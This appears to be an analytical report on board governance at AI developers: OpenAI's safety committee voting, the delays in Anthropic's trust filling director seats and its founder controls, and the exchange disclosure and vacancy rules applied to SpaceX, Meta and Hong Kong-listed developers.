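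On a committee of five, one member's vote or absence can decide whether a model is released. Under Delaware's default rules, a majority of a committee's serving members makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. OpenAI may have its own rule, but under the default, three of the five members can hold a meeting and two of those three can make the decision.

Whether a missed meeting or a tied vote blocks a model's release depends on the contract between the Foundation and the Group. It would block the release if the Group needs the committee's approval, but not if the Group can go ahead unless the committee objects. The words "approval right" and Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggest that the Group needs approval first, which is the safer arrangement. The committee had four members for two years, so it could tie whenever everyone attended.

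Three of the five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also sit on the Group's board. If everyone votes, they can approve a release over the objections of Kolter and Christiano, the only two AI researchers. On safety, though, all five have a duty to consider only the mission, and the three have experience in running a company, national security and law that the two researchers lack.

Christiano's recusal applies only to his government post, so it doesn't reduce the number of voting directors. The Foundation's notice says he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor", his title at the government's AI standards centre. In the same notice, the Foundation appointed him to the Safety and Security Committee, where he could not serve if he were recused from all OpenAI matters.

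Christiano's independence from OpenAI has other limits, though they look modest. He said on LessWrong that he owned no OpenAI shares. He also confirmed that when he left in 2021, he signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing employees. A commenter described the agreement as a lifetime ban on criticizing the company or interfering in its business relationships, but Christiano disputed that reading. Other commenters expected him to speak less freely as a director, which is probably true of any director.

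The committee's independence depends on the full board that appoints it. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, and unless OpenAI's own rules prevent it, they could vote to add or replace committee members. The California agreement requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority and a chair who sits only on the Foundation's board, but it does not bar the committee's other members from sitting on both boards.

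## How long did Anthropic's trust take to fill its board seats, and did it matter?

Anthropic lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, don't sit on the company board themselves. They gained the right to elect directors in three stages between 2023 and 2024, and each time took between eight and about fifteen months to use it. Their directors became a majority of the board in April 2026 but lost that majority 38 days later, when one of them resigned.

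### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to put safety ahead of profit but gives the public no way to make them do it. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, called this "a flexibility, not a mandate" in Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (May 2024). Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public who might suffer from its technology cannot.

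Anthropic gave the trust a new class of shares, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The company expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme risks, for instance by making sure its leaders tested models for catastrophic dangers and didn't simply race to release them first.

The documents for Anthropic's first major funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic used the two years in between to test the legal design and look for suitable people.

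Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe its rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It has places for five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first five, and the trustees now elect new ones themselves, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, but it can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data.

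Two weeks after OpenAI's crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive even with three of the five board seats. But three directors elected by the trust could have done so by an ordinary majority.

### Three rights, each used late

Time, which saw a copy of Anthropic's incorporation documents, reported that the trust could elect one of five directors at first, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Anthropic had by then raised enough money to pass the milestones that set these dates.

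Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI developers' safety commitments, obtained the certificate of incorporation from Delaware and analysed it in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). A commenter on the LessWrong copy quoted one of the milestones, which took effect only after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The sitting directors therefore had a part in deciding when that milestone took effect, although there is no sign that they delayed it.

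| Right to elect | When the trust gained it | When the trust used it | Director elected | Time unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five directors | September 2023 | May 2024 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent | 8 months |
| Two of five | July 2024 | May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | 10 months |
| Three of five | November 2024 | February 2026 | Chris Liddell, probably | 15 months |
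| Four of seven | Not public | April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | Unknown |
| A replacement for Kreps | May 2026 | Not by 7 October 2026 | Nobody | At least 4 months |

The first date is the month when, according to AI Lab Watch, the trust was due to elect a director. Stein-Perlman asked why the election came so much later and still had no answer after reading the certificate.

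Liddell's place in the table is uncertain because Anthropic didn't mention the trust when it announced his appointment. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority. That means four of the seven directors, but Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan make only three. The fourth could be Liddell or Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. In a comment on his earlier post, Stein-Perlman recalled that her seat had passed to the trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had left her in it.

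loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong user's reading of the certificate as amended in September 2026, favours Liddell. Ordinary shareholders elect two directors, Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. Investors with preferred shares elect one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust elects the other four, so Liddell must be one of its choices. But if Stein-Perlman is right about the earlier arrangement, the trustees could have counted her as one of theirs until Anthropic enlarged the board.

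Anthropic kept its public promise. In 2023 it said the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, by September 2027. The trustees had the right to elect a majority about 14 months after the announcement, and directors they had elected held a majority of seats after about 31 months.

### The trust's own empty places

The trustees were also slow to replace members who left. Of the first five, Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said that the trustees would elect replacements "in due course".

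| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Kanika Bahl, Christiano, Matheny and Zach Robinson start | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| After Kreps resigned in May 2026 | Shah, Fontaine and Ben Bernanke are in office | 3 |

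The last row comes from Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics and reviewed the trust's position as Anthropic prepared to go public. Cuéllar had evidently left by then, within months of joining. Kingston wondered whether investors had voted to shrink the trust. Reports on the November prospectus describe five trustees, but this may be the number of places rather than people.

If each new trustee filled the place that had been empty longest, Matheny's place was open for 18 months and Christiano's for 21. As far as these announcements show, the trust has not had a full set of trustees since December 2023.

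Three of the trust's five places are filled, which matters for the board because the trustees have to agree on a director before they can elect one. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know how many trustees must vote for a candidate. If a majority of those in office is enough, two people can choose most of Anthropic's directors. If the agreement requires a majority of all five places, any one of the three can hold up an appointment.

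The replacements also changed the trust's expertise. Matheny and Christiano were the two trustees with the most experience of AI safety. Fontaine is a national security specialist, Cuéllar's background is in law and international affairs, and Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought the trust now covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less expertise on the danger of people losing control of AI, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book on that subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October filing, agreed that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

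### Why an unused right is easy to miss

When three directors left OpenAI in 2023, the board lost three votes that might have gone against the chief executive, and outsiders could count the votes that remained. At Anthropic, no director lost a seat when the trustees became entitled to a majority in November 2024. Nobody had to vote to keep the board as it was, because directors of a Delaware company normally stay in office until someone elects a successor.

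The next table shows what the delays did to the balance of the board, assuming that the trust elected Liddell.

| Period | Directors the trust had elected | Other directors in office | Directors the trust could have elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 0 | 4 | 1 of 5 |
| July to November 2024 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 2 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
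| February to April 2026 | 3 | 3 | A majority |
| 14 April to 22 May 2026 | 4 | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May to at least 7 October 2026 | 3 | 3 | 4 of 7 |

Some of these gaps were vacancies. The fifth seat was empty when the trust was formed. Kreps joined the board in May 2024, but Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, left at the same time, so there were still only four directors. The fifth seat stayed empty until Hastings joined a year later.

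From May 2025 to February 2026, all five board seats were filled. The trustees were entitled to choose three of the directors but had chosen two, whom Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi could still outvote. To gain a majority, the trustees would probably have had to replace Daniela Amodei, the company's president, on the board, a much more hostile act than filling a vacant seat.

Anthropic's trustees had an easier task than OpenAI's directors in one respect. OpenAI's divided directors had to elect their own colleagues, so either side could block the other, whereas no Anthropic director had a vote on the trust's choices. The delays must therefore have come from the trustees, from the company's part in finding candidates, or from the candidates.

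The delays have reasonable explanations. The right to elect a director doesn't require the trust to do so by a certain date, and a trustee might sensibly prefer to wait for a strong candidate who first has to sell shares in a competitor. The trust also has some influence over a director who knows the trustees could replace them, but only if the trustees look likely to act. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of half or more of the voting power, so that the trust could intervene. Trustees who had already agreed on a list of candidates might manage that in five days, but it would have been difficult for a trust that needed eight months to choose Kreps.

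Kreps's resignation in May 2026 had an effect more like that of the departures at OpenAI. loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest. His departure ended the trust's majority and left the board split between three of its directors and three others. Under the certificate as it stood in October, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter, so Dario Amodei would settle a business decision that split the two groups. He presumably couldn't cast a deciding vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway.

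### Could shareholders take the right away?

The strongest criticism of the trust is that it might lose its power as soon as it used it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not published how large that majority must be. The possibility of such a vote could be enough to discourage the trustees from opposing shareholders. He thought Anthropic was withholding the details because they would look bad.

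Anthropic had presented the arrangement as a safety measure for an experiment. It expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement, but wanted a way to make changes without it if the design failed. The majority required to do so would grow with the trust's powers.

Stein-Perlman got part of his answer a few weeks later, when he obtained the certificate. Until November 2025, a change to the trust's rights needed approval either from shareholders with 75% of the votes or from a majority of each of three groups: the founders' voting shares, the shares sold in the first major funding round, and the other voting preferred shares. After that date, the 75% threshold rose to 85%, and two of the three majorities rose to 75%. Israel had told Time that Amazon and Google, the largest investors, held no voting shares, so they couldn't vote on such a change.

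Any such change to the certificate also needed the support of at least 75% of the board. Stein-Perlman thought this would give the trust strong protection once it had elected three of the five directors, so the delay in filling those seats postponed that protection.

Between November 2024 and May 2025 the board had four directors, so three votes made exactly 75%. If the rule counted only directors in office, the three whom the trust had not elected could have met the requirement without Kreps. If it counted all five authorised seats, they would have needed four votes, including Kreps's. If the trust had elected all three directors it was entitled to, the other two would have needed votes from two of them. Nobody is known to have attempted such a change, and another clause may have prevented it. Stein-Perlman read the certificate as barring Anthropic from weakening the trust's shares while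 the trust held them, though he found that reading hard to reconcile with the rest of the document.

Stein-Perlman found nothing bad in the certificate, which he called a small positive sign, but he still couldn't see the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues had written that the company, and groups of shareholders with a sufficiently large and long-held stake, could enforce that agreement. Stein-Perlman worried that this might let them control the trustees. But the right to enforce could also be quite narrow, such as a right to sue trustees who ignored the trust's purpose, and only the agreement's text would show how broad it is.

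Fortune (2026) reported in June on work by the law professor Jesse Fried, who pointed out that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. But loops found nothing in the amended certificate that would let shareholders override the trustees, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Converting the trust's shares into ordinary ones requires the trust's consent. There is also an unpublished voting agreement, which loops thought might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

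According to loops, some earlier versions of the certificate required the approval of 61% of directors, or of the investors' own director, for matters listed in a confidential agreement. Three trust-elected directors on a board of five would have been a majority but only 60%, so they would have needed a fourth director or the investors' director to agree.

### What the founders' vote adds

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 with a structure that shares control between the trust and the founders. The founders have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single Class F share held by their company, Founder LLC. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote that share, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). If they can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary public shares, according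 to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' percentage.

The founders and the trust can therefore elect every director together, and public shareholders can't elect any without the founders' support. The arrangement lasts until Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, Fortune reported in October. After that the trust would still choose most of the board, but directors would serve three-year terms, Reuters reported, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. The trust's power has no end date, though shareholders can amend it. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees, who have their own class of voting shares, support them.

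The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. NDTV Profit describes the directors it elects as a majority of the authorised seats, which would be four of seven. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei is to sit on that committee under a stock exchange exemption for companies where one holder chooses most of the directors.

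If the committee and the trustees disagree about the seventh director, the seat stays empty and the board splits three to three. If Anthropic also keeps the rule that lets the chief executive break ties, an empty seat would favour the founders on every ordinary decision. The founders would then have a reason to delay approving a candidate, and the trustees couldn't appoint one alone. Before the filing, the trustees could be blamed for leaving that seat empty, but afterwards the founders would share the responsibility.

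Requiring both sides' consent can protect the trust's independence, because neither side could remove the seventh director alone, but it can also weaken that independence, because the two sides are likely to choose someone neither finds difficult. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told ABC News that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

### Did the delays change any decision?

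There is no public evidence that filling a seat on time would have changed a decision at Anthropic. The company doesn't publish its directors' votes, and no director or trustee has described a dispute. Up to October 2026, though, trust-elected directors had held a majority of the board for only 38 days, in spring of that year. Anthropic made every important decision of its first five years, including nearly all its fundraising, outside those days.

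Filling the seats sooner with the same people might have changed very little. A different balance of votes would have mattered only if the trust's directors had disagreed with the others, which is hard to predict given the people it chose. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan have all run large companies, and Liddell has worked in business and in the White House. None is known for work on AI safety. They might have questioned a large contract or a chief executive's pay, but a researcher like Christiano would have been more likely to challenge a decision to release a model.

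Even without any directors of their own, the trustees also received some information about safety. Anthropic's policy for managing severe risks from its models required a designated staff member to report to the board and the trust every quarter and to share safety test results with both. The trustees could learn about a problem this way but had no vote to stop it. Liddell and Narasimhan now make up the board's safety and risk committee, and neither was a director before February 2026, so the committee could not have had its current members earlier.

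If the vacancy affected any decision, it was most likely the one on share structure. Anthropic prepared to go public in the summer and autumn of 2026, when the trust's fourth seat was empty and the board was evenly divided. If loops and ABC News both describe the rules correctly, the trust went from electing four directors outright to electing three and nominating one. A fourth trust-elected director would have given the trust's side the votes to reject this change.

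But the trustees could have filled the seat at any time and chose not to. Under Stein-Perlman's reading of the older certificate, Anthropic would also have needed their agreement to weaken their rights, so they probably accepted the change. They may have thought it was worth giving up the seventh seat for a structure that kept public shareholders from outvoting the founders, or they may have had little choice.

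Settling this would require the minutes. Comparable evidence about OpenAI's board came out only through a lawsuit, and nobody has yet questioned Anthropic's directors or trustees under oath about an appointment.

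## Which AI developers must fill or disclose an empty seat?

OpenAI and Anthropic could leave board seats open for months, with little explanation, because they were private companies. A publicly traded company must quickly announce that a director has left, and it must find a replacement if the departure leaves the board or its audit committee with too few independent members.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, are listed on Nasdaq. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. None of these companies has to fill every board seat. Exchanges set minimum numbers of independent directors, and a company well above the minimum can leave a seat empty indefinitely.

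### Four business days to report a departure

American listed companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, on Form 8-K. Item 5.02 of the form covers directors who leave or join. The company has four business days to file, and WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) explains that the count starts on the first business day after the event. A company that loses a director on a Monday must report it by Friday. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company has to describe it. Under SEC staff guidance, a company must also file when a director refuses to stand for re-election.

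Donald Harrison, a Google executive, told SpaceX on Wednesday 4 November 2026 that he was leaving its board, with immediate effect. SpaceX had until the following Tuesday to report this and did so on Friday, according to CNA's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board*. SpaceX stated in the filing that he had no disagreement with the company. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, gave a reason separately on his social network X, writing that Harrison had accumulated "too many conflicts of interest with Alphabet", Google's parent company (The News International's *Google executive Donald Harrison resigns from SpaceX board after decade*).

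Meta's shareholders had more warning. Meta (2026) disclosed that Hock Tan and Tracey Travis had given notice on 8 April 2026, and they retired at the annual meeting on 27 May.

Nobody had to file anything of this kind when directors left OpenAI. Accounts differ on whether Reid Hoffman left in January or March 2023, and OpenAI never announced when Fidji Simo gave up her seat in 2025. The nonprofit's annual tax return names its directors, but it can become public long after the year it covers. The 2022 return does not seem to have been public when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

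A company that reports a director's departure on Form 8-K does not have to tell investors whether it plans to find a successor, or when.

### When a company has to find a replacement

Nasdaq requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and an audit committee of at least three members, all independent. The New York Stock Exchange has the same two requirements (NYSE (2026)).

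A single departure often breaks neither rule. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists twelve candidates for Meta's board, eleven of them independent, and shareholders elected all twelve. If independent directors then left without being replaced, Meta could lose nine and still have an independent majority, with two of the remaining three. The audit committee, which needs three independent directors, would run short at the ninth departure.

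The rules also let a company choose how to get back above the minimum. A board with three independent directors out of six can restore its independent majority by appointing a fourth or by having an executive leave the board.

Under Nasdaq (2024), a company that falls below the minimum because of one vacancy must comply again by its next annual meeting or within a year, whichever comes first. If the meeting falls within 180 days of the departure, the company gets 180 days from the departure instead. It must notify Nasdaq as soon as it learns of the shortfall. Mondaq reports that the SEC approved this text.

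Suppose one of the three members of an audit committee resigns on Monday 1 February 2027 and no other director can take over the work. The company must file its Form 8-K by Friday 5 February. The deadline for filling the seat depends on the date of the annual meeting:

| Next annual meeting | Days after the resignation | Deadline for the third member |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2027 | 115 | 31 July 2027 |
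| 15 September 2027 | 226 | 15 September 2027 |
| 2 March 2028 | More than a year | 1 February 2028 |

The company therefore has between about six months and a year, which is generous by the standards of the private developers. OpenAI took eight months to add two directors after Lawrence Summers left, and Anthropic's trustees took eight months to elect their first director. Both would have been within the maximum.

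The grace period covers only one vacancy, although exchanges must still let a company correct a faulty audit committee before delisting it, as Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019) explains. The New York exchange's manual refers to this right for audit committees and gives no fixed period for a board that loses its independent majority. In a notice published by the SEC (2009), the exchange proposed requiring chief executives to report any breach of its governance rules in writing, rather than only material ones.

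Nasdaq gives newly listed companies a year to reach a majority of independent directors. Their audit committees need one qualified member on the first day of trading, two within 90 days and three within a year. If a company meets a requirement early and then loses a director, it is not in breach until the year is up, but Nasdaq counts any grace period after that from the day the director left.

### What a controlled company can skip

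Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange exempt controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, from some board independence rules. A controlled company needs an independent audit committee, but it does not need a majority of independent directors or independent pay and nominating committees.

SpaceX and Meta qualify for the exemption. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on PRI's website for responsible investors, puts Mark Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes above 61%, although he owns about 14% of the company. Microsoft cannot use the exemption because it has no controlling shareholder. Alphabet's case is less clear. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin,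 have long held just over half of the votes between them, but the exemption would apply only if they counted as a group.

OpenAI Group would probably qualify as a controlled company if it went public, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of its directors and the definition covers control by another company. The exchange would then not require a majority of independent directors, but the Group's agreement with California's attorney general does, whether or not the shares are listed. Anthropic plans to use the exemption for its nominating committee.

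Meta has chosen not to use the most important part of the exemption for controlled companies. Its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a majority of the board to be independent "notwithstanding" the company's controlled status. SpaceX told investors that it would use some of the exemptions. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026), in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control*, cite a 2024 study that found insiders held a majority of board seats at only 3% to 4% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares. David Larcker, who studies corporate governance at Stanford, told them that the exemption could make it easier for SpaceX to agree pay deals with Musk. In 2024 a judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla because the board that awarded it was not independent enough, but Musk later won a ruling that restored it.

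### SpaceX's ninth seat

SpaceX is the best recent example of how the rules work, because in its first five months as a listed company it filled one vacant board seat and another became vacant.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus for its June 2026 listing, names eight directors. The board judged all of them independent except Musk, the company's president Gwynne Shotwell, and Antonio Gracias, an investor who has been a director since 2010. The audit committee had two members, and SpaceX committed to finding a third within the year that Nasdaq allows.

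A few days later, on 16 June, SpaceX's board elected Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, to fill "the existing vacancy" and put him on the audit committee (SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026)). The prospectus had named eight directors, so that phrase implies nine authorised seats. Outsiders have never had this much information about the size of OpenAI's board.

When Harrison left in November, SpaceX's board shrank from nine directors to eight, and the number it counted as independent fell from six to five. Nasdaq's rules did not require SpaceX to replace him. The company is exempt from the requirement that a majority of directors be independent, its board still had such a majority, and he was not on the audit committee.

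SpaceX's charter makes it awkward to abolish the seat instead. Holders of Class B shares, most of which belong to Musk, elect 51% of the authorised directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of either eight or nine. Harrison was a Class B director, and his departure left four Class B directors and four elected by all shareholders. If SpaceX cut the board to eight seats, one of the four directors elected by all shareholders would have to go to make room for a fifth Class B director.

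An empty seat can matter at a controlled company when the founder is on both sides of a deal. Musk said in October that SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a committee of independent directors to consider a merger, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX director resigns from board one day after US elections*. He did not name the members. Ira Ehrenpreis, one of SpaceX's five remaining independent directors, is also on Tesla's board, which leaves four who could negotiate without being directors of both companies. One of the four, Steve Jurvetson, was a Tesla director until 2020.

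### Why a full board adds less when a founder has the votes

A founder with most of the votes can replace any directors who oppose him at the next election, however many or independent they are. Meta (2026) reported that holders of about 1.76 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, took part in its 2026 meeting. Class B holders therefore had about 66% of the votes present and could have elected every director even if all the Class A shareholders had opposed them.

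Directors at most controlled companies still have some power between elections. They can refuse to approve a transaction, demand information and, in principle, dismiss the chief executive, although a controlling founder could then use their votes to elect a new board and take the job back. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors forced the reversal of a chief executive's dismissal without any votes.

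Under SpaceX's charter, only a majority of the Class B shares can remove Musk from the board and from his leadership positions. Fortune (2026) reports that overseers of public pension funds wrote in a letter that, "as a mathematical matter", he could lose his job only by voting against himself. SpaceX's board could not remove Musk the way OpenAI's board removed Altman, whoever took Harrison's seat.

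Seats on a controlled board still have value. An audit committee can find false accounts, and directors can resign and have the company disclose a disagreement. But a vacancy on such a board can't tip a close vote over the chief executive, which was the main danger at OpenAI.

### Hong Kong's three months

Hong Kong sets a lower minimum than New York but enforces it faster. HKEX's *Authorised Representatives, Directors, Board Committees and Company Secretary*, a chapter of the exchange's listing rules, requires every listed company to have at least three independent non-executive directors, who must make up at least a third of the board. A board of ten therefore needs four. At least one of the independent directors must have accounting or financial expertise.

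A company that falls short has to tell the exchange immediately and publish an announcement with the reasons. It then has three months to appoint someone. The same deadline applies to filling seats on the audit committee, which needs at least three non-executive members, most of them independent. In the worked example above, a Hong Kong company would have had until 1 May 2027, three months before the earliest American deadline.

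These rules apply to every listed company's board, even if a founder holds most of the votes, so Zhipu and MiniMax must announce and fix any shortfall.

Hong Kong is also stricter about who counts as independent. On Nasdaq, owning 5% of a company's shares does not by itself disqualify a director, as Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) explains. In Hong Kong, a director with 5% or more will not normally count as independent, and one with more than 1% has to prove their independence. The exchange also questions the independence of any director who is on the board specifically to protect one investor's interests. Harrison, who joined SpaceX's board as part of Google's investment, might well have failed that test. SpaceX's directors treated him as independent because business between the two companies stayed below a set share of revenue. About five months later, by Musk's account, he left because of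 conflicts of interest.

New limits on how many other boards an independent director may sit on will shrink the pool of candidates, making it harder to find a new director in three months. Charltons' *Summary of HKEX Corporate Governance Consultation Conclusions Effective 1 July 2025* reports that existing companies have until their first annual meeting after 1 July 2028 to comply, but newly listed companies get no delay. The limits should leave directors with more time for the job, which research on distracted directors suggests is valuable.

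### Would these rules have changed OpenAI's 2023?

OpenAI's board fell to six directors, three of them employees, when Will Hurd left on 13 July 2023. If OpenAI had been a listed company and its three non-employee directors had counted as independent, half of its board would have been independent.

Under Nasdaq's rules, Hurd's departure would have put OpenAI in breach, because three independent directors out of six is not a majority. If the next annual meeting had fallen within 180 days, OpenAI would have had until 9 January 2024 to comply. With a later meeting, it could have had until 13 July 2024. Either way, OpenAI would still have been within the grace period when Altman was dismissed on 17 November 2023.

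There would have been no breach in Hong Kong. Three independent directors were enough, and they made up half the board, more than the one-third the exchange required.

So neither exchange would have forced the directors to end their deadlock before the crisis. The disclosure rules would probably have mattered more. OpenAI would have had to announce each of the three departures within four business days and formally notify Nasdaq in July that employees now held half the seats. Investors and journalists would have had a reason to ask about the search for new directors while it was under way.

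### What AI laws ask of boards

Laws on advanced AI have mostly regulated what developers publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance meant to ensure staff follow it. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses.

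The duty to send directors quarterly reports is useful for a board that depends on managers for its information, as OpenAI's did when a director heard only by chance about the GPT-4 test in India. But SB 53 sets no minimum number of directors, so a company can meet this duty with a board of only three.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It too covers safety plans and incident reports, and it does not regulate who sits on the board.

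Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to making someone responsible for overseeing severe risks, which can be a board committee such as a risk or audit committee. They also commit to providing the people, money and information that the job needs. A regulator could argue that a mostly empty committee does not meet that commitment. However, the code is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how many members a committee needs or how soon a departing member must be replaced. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

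### Extending the duties, and the case against haste

Investors' campaigns at the listed developers have focused on votes. In June 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors wrote to SpaceX to criticise its shares' unequal voting rights, which have no expiry date, and also raised its use of the controlled-company exemptions (CII 2026). If SpaceX gave up those exemptions, losing its independent majority would start Nasdaq's deadline for restoring it, as it would at an ordinary company. Barchart (2026) reported that shareholders rejected the outside proposals at Meta's 2026 meeting, which was predictable because one man holds most of the votes.

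For private developers, the simplest reform would be to copy Item 5.02. A law could require any company above some threshold of size or computing power to announce a director's departure within a few days and to publish its number of authorised seats. This would cost almost nothing, and it would have settled whether OpenAI's board had any legal vacancies after 2023, which the company's documents leave unclear.

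A deadline for filling seats is harder to justify. A company in a hurry may take whoever is available, and the chief executive is often best placed to suggest someone quickly. Jenter and colleagues suspected this happened at German companies that the law required to enlarge their boards, though their evidence was weak.

Botha's appointment at SpaceX shows what critics worry about. He has substantial audit experience and was PayPal's chief financial officer, but he has also known Musk for about 25 years, and a member of his family works at SpaceX for more than $120,000 a year. TNW's *Sequoia’s Roelof Botha joins the SpaceX board, days after the record IPO* questioned how far he could be called "independent". But SpaceX had a year to fill the audit seat and filled it in less than a week, so the deadline can't explain why it chose someone familiar.

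A deadline for filling seats might also have worked badly at OpenAI, where the directors could not agree on whom to appoint. It could have pushed them into the obvious compromise of one safety specialist and one business executive, or given an advantage to whichever side was less worried about missing the deadline.

Nasdaq can threaten to delist a company's shares, but a private developer has no listing to lose. A legislature would have to choose another sanction, such as a fine or a ban on releasing new models until the seat was filled. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made a deadline for one particular seat a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. That worked because OpenAI needed their agreement at the time.
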